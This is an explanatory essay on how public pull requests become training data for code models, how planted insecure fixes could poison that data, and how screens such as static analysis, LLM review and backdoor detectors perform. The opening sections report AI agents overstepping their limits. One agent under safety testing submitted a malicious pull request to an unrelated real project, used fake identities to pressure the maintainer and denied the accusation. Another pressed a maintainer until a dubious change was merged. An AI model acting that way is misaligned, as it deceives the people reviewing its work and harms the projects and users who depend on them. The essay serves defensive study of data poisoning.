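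AI agents may make it easier to build a good record as a contributor. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) covers a warning from the security company Socket, after an agent emailed one of its developers offering to work on a database he maintains. The agent disclosed that it was an AI and cited more than six merged pull requests in another project as a reference. Socket worried about what such records could make possible later. A list of merged changes used to take time to produce, so it is a weaker sign of commitment if agents can produce one quickly.

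### An AI agent's malicious pull request

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public GitHub project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the agent's hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, the agent was supposed to break into a simulated network. Instead, it opened a pull request on the project, which was unrelated to the test, and created false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The agent was running Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-access Anthropic model, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

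The pull request contained a working bug fix as well as malicious code, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A student at the University of Texas at Dallas read the pull request and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation, and a second account under its control supported the denial. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the student, who didn't know an AI ran the accounts, began to doubt their own finding. The student ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

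The agent was trying to break into a computer, not to influence training data. It had wrongly concluded that the project would give it a way into the network it was supposed to attack. Code written to break into a computer has to do something harmful when it runs, so running it in isolation could settle the argument. A fix that only leaves out a security check behaves normally in such a test, unless the tester already suspects which check is missing. The student's success is therefore weak evidence that bystanders would catch a subtler fake.

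The AISI incident is also only one case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, but most of those actions weren't pull requests, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. AISI credits human review with preventing the worst outcomes, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

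Human review failed in another case that year. An AI agent sent a series of changes to Fedora (a version of Linux) and related projects. One supposedly fixed a fault that stopped computers from starting, but its code seemed unrelated to that fault. The agent kept answering objections with plausible justifications until a maintainer, unlike the student, gave in and merged the change into Fedora's installer. *An AI agent submitted code to Fedora* (2026) notes that the developers reversed it seven days later.

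### Rejected and unreviewed code

Rejecting a change keeps it out of the project but usually leaves it on the internet. The University of Minnesota disclosure links to public mailing-list archives that still contain the three flawed patches. GitHub normally keeps closed pull requests and their discussion visible. The Fedora agent's commits and pull requests remained public after the developers reversed its change. Material is sometimes removed, as when AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left behind, but someone has to recognise the problem and ask.

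A rejected patch leaves a record of its rejection, so builders of training datasets can leave out pull requests that nobody merged. Code in a person's own repository has no such record, because nobody else had to approve it. Wu and Lu cite a count of more than 37.6 million public GitHub repositories in August 2020, and few of them can have nearly as many reviewers as the kernel.

Merged status is still useful to a dataset builder. In a project with several active developers, it usually means that someone with a stake in the software looked at the change and found it acceptable. The benefit depends on how much more often reviewers reject fake fixes than honest ones. If they rejected, hypothetically, 60% of fakes and 20% of honest fixes, keeping only merged changes would roughly halve the share of fakes in the data. If they rejected both at the same rate, the share wouldn't change. Nobody has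 measured the real rates, and the three Minnesota patches are far too few to estimate them.

A merge also means different things in different projects. In a one-person project, the author merges their own code, so a merge doesn't show that anyone else has read it. In the kernel, it may mean that one trusted developer read the change and the others relied on that review. Maintainers also decide whether a change is good enough for their own software, not whether it's a good example to copy. A shortcut that is harmless in a small tool for private use could be dangerous in a program that handles strangers' data.

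Reviewers can also merge a fix that developers later have to repair or reverse. Developers had repaired 25 of the faulty Minnesota commits by the time of the audit, but the original commits remain in the kernel's history as accepted fixes. Someone who collected Fedora's installer code during the seven days before the reversal would have recorded the agent's change as a merged bug fix, and nothing in the project's history would yet have contradicted it.

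## How public bug fixes become training data

Model developers can train a model to reproduce the edit in a published bug fix, turn the fix into an exercise for the model to solve, or collect the repaired file along with millions of others for training. Only some of these methods teach the model to write the text of the fix, so a fake fix could do more damage with some methods than with others.

### One fix in the Clean-PR pipeline

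In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how they built Clean-PR, a dataset of pull requests for mid-training. They started with 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 GitHub repositories.

In an invented example of this process, a user reports that a program crashes when it receives a single sequence instead of a batch. Another programmer opens a pull request that changes how the program reads the size of its input. A maintainer comments that the new version is safer, then merges the pull request.

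The pipeline first removes pull requests that seem unlikely to be useful for training. About 38% of the raw collection changed no source code in the 12 chosen programming languages, 25% seemed to come from bots, and 24.5% lacked a merge or approval. These groups can overlap. The detailed rules accept a pull request that is either merged or approved, so a few may have been approved but never merged. The example passes because a person wrote it, a maintainer merged it, and it changes a Python file.

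The programmer's description mentions the bug report's number, so the pipeline looks up the report and adds its text. The model then gets both the user's account of the problem and the programmer's short summary of the solution.

Next, the pipeline rewrites the edit, because an ordinary diff refers to line numbers, which models handle badly. Clean-PR replaces the line numbers with the shortest passage around the change that occurs only once in the file, followed by the new version of that passage. A program then makes the replacement in the old file and discards the example unless the result matches the new file exactly. This check confirms that the example records the programmer's change correctly, but it can't detect whether the change itself is bad.

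These steps left 3.05 million pull requests, or 18.59% of the original collection. Zhu and colleagues then dropped pull requests that changed more than five source files, applied some limits on length and format, and took at most 2,000 pull requests from any one repository. About 2.02 million remained, so no repository can supply more than about 0.1% of the dataset. The limit on files favours small changes, and a fake bug fix would probably be small too.

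Each finished example combines the repository's name, the description, the old code, the edit and any useful comments in one text. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight code model, to predict the edits, going through the whole set twice.

For comparison, they also processed the same raw collection with the older rules used for the StarCoder2 model. Those rules kept about 100 pull requests from a repository with more than 1,000 usable ones, while Clean-PR would keep up to 2,000. A fix in a large project can therefore be many times more likely to enter one dataset than another, even if both datasets start from the same data.

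### Better repairs, but no security check

Zhu and colleagues tested the results on two versions of SWE-bench, Lite (300 problems) and Verified (500 problems). SWE-bench gives models real bug reports from GitHub and runs each project's tests on their repairs.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Official assistant version | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuned by the researchers, no pull requests in mid-training | 11.3% | 17.6% |
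| Same fine-tuning after mid-training on StarCoder2-style data | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Same fine-tuning after mid-training on Clean-PR | 24.3% | 30.6% |

The paper emphasises gains of 13.6 points on Lite and 12.3 on Verified over the official assistant version. The model in the second row is a fairer comparison because it had the same fine-tuning, and the gain over it is 13.0 points on both tests. The scores themselves are low by current standards. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), for example, reports 73.1% on Verified for a much larger model working as an agent. But an improvement of this size from public data gives developers a strong reason to keep collecting pull requests.

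None of the steps that Zhu and colleagues describe checks whether a fix is secure. Their one rule related to security removes pull requests whose descriptions contain a phrase typical of automated security scans, to reduce noise. If someone had merged the bad Zune repair with a suitable description and a link to the bug report, it would probably have passed every step.

The researchers did check the code closely for a different problem, SWE-bench answers leaking into the training data. They excluded the benchmark's repositories, looked for identical files elsewhere and searched for shared runs of code. Dataset builders have an obvious incentive to do this, because leaked answers would invalidate the results. Insecure training examples wouldn't affect a SWE-bench score unless the tests covered the weakness.

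The paper briefly warns that models like this could introduce subtle vulnerabilities. But its experiments measure only whether the repairs work, so it's unclear whether Clean-PR affected the security of the model's code.

### Fixes as exercises

Developers can also use a bug fix without showing it to the model. In exercises like those for Nemotron 3 Super, an agent starts from the unfixed code and its repair is checked with the project's tests, so the human fix may serve only to confirm that the exercise has a solution.

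DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built exercises like this from millions of pairs of bug reports and pull requests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that simple rules and a language model selected pairs with a reasonable description, a related human fix and tests. An agent then set up each project so its tests would run. DeepSeek accepted an exercise only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any passing test. The final training run included 24,667 coding tasks and rewarded the model according to fixed rules about the outcome.

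*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a similar system at MiniMax, another Chinese company. The system starts from merged pull requests with relevant tests and covers more than ten programming languages. MiniMax first checks that the human fix passes, then judges the agent's repair by the tests that should start to pass and those that should continue to pass.

MiniMax also turns some fixes into test-writing exercises. The agent has to write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so the human fix defines the right answer. If the fix left a security weakness in place, a test that exposed it would fail on both versions, and the agent would get no credit.

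Most fixes never become exercises, because they don't improve any test results. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran tests on 102,582 pairs of project versions, one from just before a merged pull request and one from just after. In 74.5% of the pairs the tests didn't improve. Another 20.8% failed while running the tests and 2.5% during setup, which left 2,308 usable exercises. The material covered 2012 to 2025, so model developers may still use a fix more than a decade after its merge.

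Liang and colleagues then had two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, attempt the exercises, and trained smaller models to imitate 3,693 of the successful attempts. Those attempts did not include the human fixes. The training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 4.0% to 30.0%.

In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent write tests to make up for a shortage of them. They made 100,000 exercises from 6 million pull requests and trained a smaller model on successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent could read the human fix when writing the tests, so any mistake in the fix could affect what the tests accepted.

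| Pipeline | Starting material | Kept | Code the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 16.4 million pull requests | 2.02 million (12%) | The human fixes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 million pull requests | 100,000 (1.7%) | Another model's successful attempts |
| Liang and colleagues | 102,582 pairs of project versions | 2,308 (2.2%) | Other models' successful attempts |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Millions of pairs of bug reports and pull requests | 24,667 | Specialist models' output and its own rewarded attempts |

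The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Liang and colleagues removed many unsuitable changes before running any tests. Still, a fix seems far more likely to enter a dataset like Clean-PR than to become an exercise.

Later reports suggest that exercises remain important. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes building them from GitHub bug reports, pull requests and commits, then training the model on successful attempts before training it by reward. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek adapted the DeepSeek-V3.2 process to train its specialist models and added data from agents' work to mid-training.

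### Copying a fix compared with passing its tests

Suppose a fake bug fix stops a real crash but leaves out a permission check that the function needs. If a developer includes the fix in a dataset like Clean-PR, the model is trained to write the function without the check. One such example among two million may have no measurable effect, but any effect would be in the direction the attacker wants.

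In an exercise based on the same fix, the model writes its own repair. If the tests don't cover permissions, repairs with and without a permission check both earn full reward. Training then does little to favor either, so the model will probably keep doing whatever it did before. A genuine fix with the same gap in its tests would have had the same result, so the fake one adds almost nothing.

Exercises are therefore a fairly good defence against copying a fake fix, but their tests are a weak point. In many pull requests the same person supplies the fix and the tests, and DeepSeek selected only pull requests that came with tests. An author who overlooked a weakness probably didn't test for it, and a dishonest author could write tests that treat insecure behaviour as correct. Training would then reward the model for insecure code even though it had never seen the fix.

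Checking the exercise against the human fix wouldn't reveal this, because the tests would match the fix. Even a good security test that failed both before and after the fix wouldn't disqualify the exercise, because DeepSeek's rule requires only that at least one test go from failing to passing and that none go from passing to failing.

Someone could check a fix more independently by writing tests from the bug report without reading the fix. This would be difficult for millions of pull requests. Zhao and colleagues found that many pull requests have uninformative descriptions or no link to a bug report, and that many repositories lack thorough tests.

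Clean-PR has about 80 times as many fixes as DeepSeek-V3.2 had coding exercises, so each fix is a much smaller share of its dataset. In training by reward, a model usually attempts each exercise several times and learns from the differences between the attempts' scores. One exercise with bad tests could therefore have more influence than one bad edit in Clean-PR, though none of these papers measures this.

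After training by reward, developers often return to training by imitation. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as programming, then used their output to train DeepSeek-V3.2, which came close to matching them even before its own training by reward. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a different method with more than ten specialist teachers. The final model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards those of a relevant teacher. If a coding specialist had learned an insecure habit from bad tests, either method could pass it on, even if the final model's training used none of the specialist's original exercises. The reports show that useful skills transfer well but don't test whether insecure habits do.

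### Files and web pages in pretraining

A fix can also enter pretraining as part of an ordinary source file. The file usually has no diff or description attached, so the model trains on the repaired function but not on the code it replaced or the claim that it fixes a bug. Without them, an attacker can't benefit from a persuasive explanation, and the model gets no direct training in how to repair that kind of bug.

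It is also a tiny part of the data. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives a total of 28.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for pretraining and mid-training. Clean-PR's training set has 17.7 billion tokens, which would be about 0.06% of that total. But much of the rest is unrelated to any given coding task, so it wouldn't counteract an insecure habit.

GLM-5's developers collected fresh copies of files from major code-hosting sites, along with more web pages that contain code. This gave them 28% more unique code data after they removed near-duplicates. Fresh copies include corrections that maintainers have made since the last collection, but also anything else people have published in the meantime.

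Removing near-duplicates makes it harder to gain influence by publishing the same file many times, but it can also discard bug fixes. A one-line fix leaves a long file almost unchanged, so the process may keep only one version. Unless the rules account for dates or later corrections, that could be the faulty version.

Developers also score the quality of their data. MiniMax used models and classifiers to rate documents on several criteria and gave the better ones more weight in pretraining, and the GLM-5 developers sampled code according to quality. This probably reduces the influence of careless or broken code. But a fake bug fix written by a competent programmer might score well, and the extra weight would then increase its influence. Whether such scoring detects insecure code depends on what the developers trained it to recognise, and neither report mentions security as a criterion.

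DeepSeek filtered out web content generated in bulk or from templates, saying this was to avoid model collapse, in which models get worse by learning from other models' output. The filter might also catch crude, mass-produced poisoned pages, but it would be less useful against a few carefully written ones.

### Rewritten and synthetic data

Many developers use models to rewrite public material before training on it. Liang and colleagues had a model write bug reports from summaries of the code change and the failing tests. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes adding missing information to exercises, planting extra bugs to make them harder, and merging neighbouring changes into longer tasks. MiniMax also turned Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers into exercises for agents that work in a terminal.

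Rewriting could make poisoning less effective. A model that writes a new description would probably discard unusual wording, and one that writes new code might restore a missing check without being asked. But rewriting could also make poisoning worse if a developer creates several exercises from one pull request and keeps its tests, because a single set of bad tests can then affect all of them.

Fully synthetic tasks depend much less on individual contributors. DeepSeek had an agent write 4,417 tasks for general agents in artificial settings, such as planning a trip within a budget, along with the programs that checked the answers. Its coding tasks still came from real projects. Synthetic data also passes on traits of the model that generated it, so a developer who replaces public code with another model's output has to trust that model's training data instead.

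### Tampering with published datasets

A dataset can also change after someone has selected its contents, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many large image datasets were lists of web addresses, and each developer downloaded the images separately, so the content at an address could change after the dataset's creators had checked it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two popular datasets in 2022 for about $60.

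The researchers also looked at datasets made from scheduled copies of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers may correct a harmful edit within minutes, but the correction comes too late if the site is copied first. The researchers showed that such attacks were practical but did not poison a dataset themselves.

The researchers warned the datasets' maintainers, and several began to publish checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Developers can compare a download's checksum with the published one and reject the file if the two differ. This check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a resized image, so developers lose some usable data.

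Checksums would do little against a fake bug fix. The fix is already insecure when the dataset's creators collect it, so their checksum would only confirm that every developer received the same insecure code. Still, the 2023 work undermined the common assumption that web-scale datasets were too large for an individual to influence. The low price applied to image datasets with a particular flaw, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of influencing a code model.

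### What closed laboratories disclose

The companies behind the strongest closed models publish much less about their data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) lists public internet data, material from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) lists similar categories, including data from users who opted in and data that Anthropic generated. It mentions removing duplicates and classifying data as part of cleaning.

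In these system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic don't list the code repositories they used, the number of pull requests, or the rules for accepting them. They also don't say whether anyone checked the code's security before training. They may well run such checks privately, since both have security teams and good reasons not to describe their filters to attackers. It's a reasonable guess that they also turn pull requests into exercises, since this works well for companies that do describe it, but the system cards don't confirm it.

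Even the more open reports differ in how much outsiders can verify. Zhu and colleagues plan to release their dataset, Clean-PR, with a link to the source repository for each example, and Liang and colleagues name the 311 repositories behind their exercises. The DeepSeek and MiniMax reports describe their methods in detail but don't identify individual pull requests. A maintainer who discovered a fake fix could look for it in Clean-PR after the release, but would have to ask DeepSeek, MiniMax, OpenAI or Anthropic whether their models had been trained on it.

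## Screening bug fixes before training

Before training, model developers can check the bug fixes they have collected and remove any that look insecure or suspicious. Clean-PR contains roughly two million fixes, and its own filters don't check for security. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person almost 190 working years. The first pass therefore has to be automatic, and at that scale even a low error rate affects thousands of fixes.

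### Static analysis

A static analyser checks source code against rules that describe known kinds of fault. One rule might flag code that puts a user's text straight into a database command. The analyser can show that the code contains such a pattern, but a clean result means only that none of its rules matched.

According to *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), recent studies found that a single leading analyser can flag vulnerabilities in roughly half of the real commits that contributed to them. False alarms and gaps in their rules still discourage people from using such tools daily.

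The gaps can be large. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) set out to check for 25 of the most dangerous types of weakness with CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, but CodeQL covered only some of them. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free rules for another analyser, Semgrep, found none of the known vulnerabilities in four web plugins, although they produced 19 other warnings. A language model found three of the four. Four plugins are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and better rules might have helped Semgrep.

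Using two analysers can catch some flaws that one would miss. *PurpCode* (2025) compared CodeQL with another analyser, CodeGuru, on code written by models. In one example, CodeGuru caught a flaw that could let someone exhaust a program's resources, while CodeQL missed it and flagged a minor problem with a variable. But CodeQL also gave false alarms for the weaknesses it reported most often, and a developer who combines two tools gets the false alarms of both.

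Static analysis takes fairly little compute, since it doesn't need to run the code or call a language model. Preparing the code for analysis may take more work. Tools that trace data through a program work best with the whole project, but a training example may contain only an edit and a few lines around it. For a thorough check, the developer would have to recover the right version of the project for each fix.

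### Tests

Tests require a working copy of the project. They can show that the code gives the right result in the cases someone thought to try, so they are much better at checking whether a fix works than whether it is secure.

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) measured this difference on security patches written by models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.832 for keeping the program's existing behaviour and 0.251 for security. Each patch's security score was all or nothing, so only about a quarter of the patches removed the vulnerability. These patches weren't deliberately fake, so the results don't give an error rate for planted fixes, but they show that a program can pass most of its ordinary tests while the vulnerability remains.

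A more specific check is a proof-of-concept test, which feeds the program an input known to exploit the vulnerability and confirms that the exploit no longer works. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) explains that a patch may pass by stopping the demonstrated crash without repairing its cause. Training on patches that pass this way teaches a model to write superficial repairs. Fake bug fixes that add a new weakness are also hard to catch with this test, because nobody has written a proof of concept for a vulnerability they don't know about.

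Tests are also hard to run at scale, because running them requires installing each project with the right versions of everything it depends on. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who kept only fixes with working, relevant tests would lose most of the data, including many good fixes.

### Review by a language model

A language model can read a diff together with its description and the surrounding code, and it can detect a weakness that no rule describes. However, it can be wrong, and its measured accuracy varies a lot from test to test.

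*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine major systems, including the Firefox browser. A model got credit only for findings that matched the actual vulnerability. The models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol did best. Running a model inside OpenAI's security tool lowered the detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because of reviews in which the model gave no verdict, while Anthropic's tool raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost.

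The best of these detection rates is impressive for such large systems. But Yang and colleagues chose changes known to be harmful, so the rates don't show how often the same reviewers would object to a sound change.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested models for both kinds of error. They showed each model a vulnerable C or C++ function and, separately, the fixed version. The model had to flag the first and clear the second, which is close to what a screen for bug fixes has to do. The table gives the results for 1,000 pairs.

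| Model | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 11.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4% | 56.7% | 25.4% |

Someone who flipped a coin for each function would judge 25% of the pairs correctly. The models tended to give both versions in a pair the same answer and rarely got a pair exactly backwards, so they weren't simply guessing. They seem to have reacted mainly to the code that the two versions share, and too little to the fix.

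Common scoring methods can hide this problem. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025) introduced JitVul, a set of 879 vulnerable and 879 harmless samples based on commits that introduced and later fixed the same weaknesses. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a published result on JitVul in which GPT-4o had an F1 score, a standard measure combining detection rate and precision, of about 66 out of 100 but judged only 1% of the pairs correctly.

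The test was harder than a real screen needs to be, because the models saw each function without the rest of the program, and some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. Nobody measured how well people do on the same pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system that first worked out how the code was supposed to behave and then judged 64% of pairs correctly on another set, far more than any single model given only the function. Some of the test's labels may also be wrong, since an earlier study they cite found that 20% to 71% of labels in vulnerability datasets were incorrect.

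Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents*, gave the reviewer more information: the commit message, the diff and the files it changed. Several copies of a model then inferred the commit's purpose, listed possible weaknesses and rechecked them. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, the system caught 51 of 106 commits that introduced vulnerabilities (48%) and wrongly flagged 22 of 135 that fixed them (16%). Without the last round of checking, it caught nine more harmful commits but also flagged eight more fixes.

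The model might have seen these old vulnerabilities in training, so Chen and colleagues also tested the system on 20 commits linked to recent ones. It caught 6 of the 11 harmful commits and wrongly flagged 3 of the 9 fixes. The sample is small, but there is no sign in it that the main result depended on memory.

The full procedure cost about 4.9 cents per commit, which would come to about $98,000 for two million fixes, an amount that a company training large models can afford. Asking the same model for just a verdict cost 0.8 cents per commit, or about $16,000 for two million, but caught only 9% of the harmful commits.

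### Screening two million fixes

Even a much more accurate screen would mostly flag honest fixes if planted ones were rare. Suppose a dataset contains 2,015,708 fixes, about as many as Clean-PR, and someone planted 250 of them. A screen that catches 80% of the planted fixes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 20,355 fixes, of which 200, or roughly 1%, would be planted. Reading all the flagged fixes at ten minutes each would take about 3,400 hours.

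With a second check, the developer could remove a fix only if both checks flag it, which removes fewer honest fixes, or remove it if either does, which catches more planted ones. The table assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first and that its mistakes are independent of the first's.

| Rule for removing a fix | Planted fixes removed | Other fixes removed | Planted fixes left |
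|---|---|---|---|
| The first check flags it | 200 | 20,155 | 50 |
| Both checks flag it | 160 | 202 | 90 |
| Either check flags it | 240 | 40,108 | 10 |

If both checks have to agree, 44% of the flagged fixes are planted, and a person could read the whole list in about 60 hours. This rule is better for investigating an attack. If the goal is only to clean the training data, it is worse than using one check because it leaves 90 planted fixes in place.

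A developer who wants clean data may not need to read the flagged fixes. Discarding every fix that either check flags would remove 2% of the dataset and leave only 10 planted fixes. Of the discarded fixes, 99 in 100 would be honest, but little harm is done when a model misses an honest bug fix. Zhu and colleagues had already discarded almost 88% of their raw collection to make Clean-PR, so losing another 2% seems acceptable.

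The two checks are probably less independent than this assumes. Two language models have learned from much of the same public code, so they may miss the same weaknesses. Pairing a language model with a static analyser should help because they work differently, but a subtle weakness may still be hard for both to detect. If both checks missed exactly the same planted fixes, removing everything that either flagged would still leave 50 of them.

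The error rates in the example are also lower than those in the studies above. At the rates that Chen and colleagues measured, a screen would catch about 120 of the 250 planted fixes and wrongly flag about 328,000 others, or 16% of the dataset. At the rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on single functions, it would discard more than half of the dataset. Both studies used code with a history of vulnerabilities, so ordinary fixes, such as those to a page's layout, would presumably cause fewer false alarms.

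The losses would also be uneven. A screen will probably raise most of its false alarms on code that handles passwords, memory or input from strangers, because that's where vulnerabilities usually occur. Discarding 2% of all fixes could therefore remove a much larger share of the examples that show a model how to repair such code properly. A developer could limit the damage by checking what kinds of fix the screen flags and giving those fixes a slower, more accurate review before discarding them.

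### Planted weaknesses and honest mistakes

Screening for insecure code can't show why someone wrote it. The bad Zune repair would have looked the same if its author had introduced the date error on purpose. Reviewers who know the people involved can also misjudge their intent, as the kernel developers did when they assumed a faulty patch from the University of Minnesota was another experiment.

A person who plants a subtle weakness has good reason to make it look like an ordinary mistake, and such mistakes are common. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 1% of the honest fixes in the example are insecure. That would be about 20,000 honest mistakes, 80 times the number of planted fixes. Even with a perfect detector of insecure code, only about 1.2% of the flagged fixes would be planted. The rest would also be insecure, so the detector would still be working correctly.

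For training, it hardly matters whether an insecure fix was planted or was an honest mistake, because the result is equally bad if a model learns to copy it. Removing both kinds should make the model's code more secure, even if nobody has ever planted a fake fix in the data. This seems to me the strongest practical argument for screening, since honest mistakes certainly exist.

What the developer should do next depends on whether the faulty fix was planted deliberately. Someone who planted one fix may have planted others, so it would make sense to check everything else from the same account and warn the project's maintainers. If the contributor made an honest mistake, a bug report is enough. The developer usually can't tell which it was from the code alone.

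### Searching for unusual samples

Statistical screens flag training samples that differ from the rest, without checking whether the code is secure. Most published screens are designed to detect backdoors, because a trigger tends to leave the same traces in many samples.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, tested one of these screens on public Java code to which they had added a very small number of poisoned samples. They used the code to train three fairly small code summarizers, models that describe in words what a piece of code does. A reviewer relying on such a description might approve harmful code if a backdoor makes the code sound harmless.

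With 20 poisoned samples among 300,000, the most successful backdoor worked in 82.9% of the tests that contained its trigger, but no backdoor worked more than 14.1% of the time when the same 20 samples were in the full training set of 454,451. Training the models on one sample at a time, as was normally done, also made the attack more effective. In another experiment, with 0.1% of the samples poisoned, Wang and colleagues trained on 32 at a time instead, and the average success rate fell from over 80% to below 5%.

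The screen, called spectral signature, uses a model to turn each sample into a list of numbers. It then finds the main direction in which these lists vary and flags the samples that lie furthest along it. Earlier studies reported that when 1% of the samples were poisoned, over 90% of those it flagged were poisoned. Wang and colleagues tried it on one dataset with 8 poisoned samples in 10,000 and another with 20 in 300,000, and it found none of them. So few samples probably have too little effect on the overall variation to stand out.

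The screen's failure is slightly weaker evidence against screening than it seems, because the researchers set it to flag only 12 samples in the first dataset and 30 in the second. Following earlier work, they chose one and a half times the number of samples they had poisoned. A developer willing to discard 1% of the data would have flagged 100 and 3,000 samples, and might have caught some of the poisoned ones. But a developer wouldn't know how many poisoned samples to expect, and the calculation was already too slow to be practical for 300,000 samples.

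*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with a method called KillBadCode, which relies on most code being repetitive and therefore easy to predict. The method first trains a very simple language model on about 2,000 clean code samples. It then deletes each word or symbol in the suspect dataset in turn and measures whether the remaining code becomes more predictable. Honest programmers use odd words too, so the method adds up each word's effect over the whole dataset instead of judging it by a single occurrence. Finally, it removes every sample that contains any of the ten most suspicious words.

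In 20 tests covering five kinds of poisoning and four programming tasks, KillBadCode found every poisoned sample. The reported average false-alarm rate is 8.30%, although the 20 individual results average 6.8%, and the highest was 23.4%. On the code repair task, which used a dataset of bug fixes, training on the cleaned data reduced the average attack success rate from almost 100% to 3.8%. The method took 5 to 43 minutes, depending on the task. When the researchers made the triggers look more natural, it still found about 95% of poisoned samples.

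*MT4DP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests code-search models for poisoning instead of inspecting their training data. A poisoned search model might rank insecure code higher whenever a query contains a particular common word. MT4DP replaces common words in a query with a rare synonym or a blank and checks whether the ranking changes more than it should.

MT4DP scored about three times as high as the best older method on the researchers' main measure, but it still made a lot of mistakes. On average, only 19.45% of the queries it flagged were poisoned. Its average accuracy was 75.18%, while a method that never flagged anything would have been 90% accurate, because 90% of the queries were clean. In one typical test, the scores imply that MT4DP flagged 298 of 1,000 queries and caught 57 of the 100 poisoned ones. It was more useful for comparing words, since in one example the targeted word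 had far more flagged queries than any other.

| | Spectral signature | KillBadCode | MT4DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Training samples | Training samples | The rankings of a trained search model |
| Share poisoned in the test | 0.08% and 0.0067% | 1% in the main tests | 10% of queries |
| Poisoned items found | None | All | About half |
| Clean items wrongly flagged | At most 30 samples | 8.30% of samples on average | About a quarter of queries |

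These conditions differ too much for a fair ranking. Each of KillBadCode's main tests had at least 200 poisoned samples to add up, and the results don't show what would happen with eight. In the hypothetical dataset of two million fixes, 250 planted ones would make up 0.012%, which is much closer to the conditions in which spectral signature failed. At a false alarm rate of 8.30%, KillBadCode would discard about 167,000 honest fixes from that dataset.

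None of these tests used poisoning without a trigger. A fix that leaves out a security check may contain no unusual word for KillBadCode to delete. The statistical methods are therefore best seen as a defence against backdoors, while a search for insecure code might catch fake fixes with or without a trigger.

A model can behave unusually without having been poisoned. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing Code Understanding* that models trained on clean data often develop weaknesses similar to those caused by poisoning, because some ordinary name happens to occur mostly with one answer. Screening the data before training didn't reliably prevent this.

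### Provenance and official guidance

Provenance checks examine the history of a fix instead of its code. A developer can record the project, the author's account, the date, whether anyone reviewed the change, and a checksum that reveals later changes to the file. A digital signature can show that the holder of a key approved the file, but not that the code is secure. For example, Jia Tan had control of XZ Utils and could have signed the malicious release like any other.

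Commit authors supply the names and dates in a commit themselves and can rewrite them later, so a hosting site's own record of when it received a change is more reliable because it is harder to fake. Provenance has a detection rate and a false alarm rate in the usual sense only if a developer turns it into a rule, such as rejecting every account less than a year old. Such a rule would be easy to apply but would exclude many honest newcomers.

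Good records may be most useful after somebody discovers a fake fix. A developer can use them to find out which datasets contain the fix, which models were trained on those datasets and what else the same account contributed. Without records, the developer has to search for copies of the code, which is difficult if another model has rewritten it.

In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), NIST advises developers to check new or altered data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it. It also advises them to track where the data came from, when they know it, and to state which data has no known origin.

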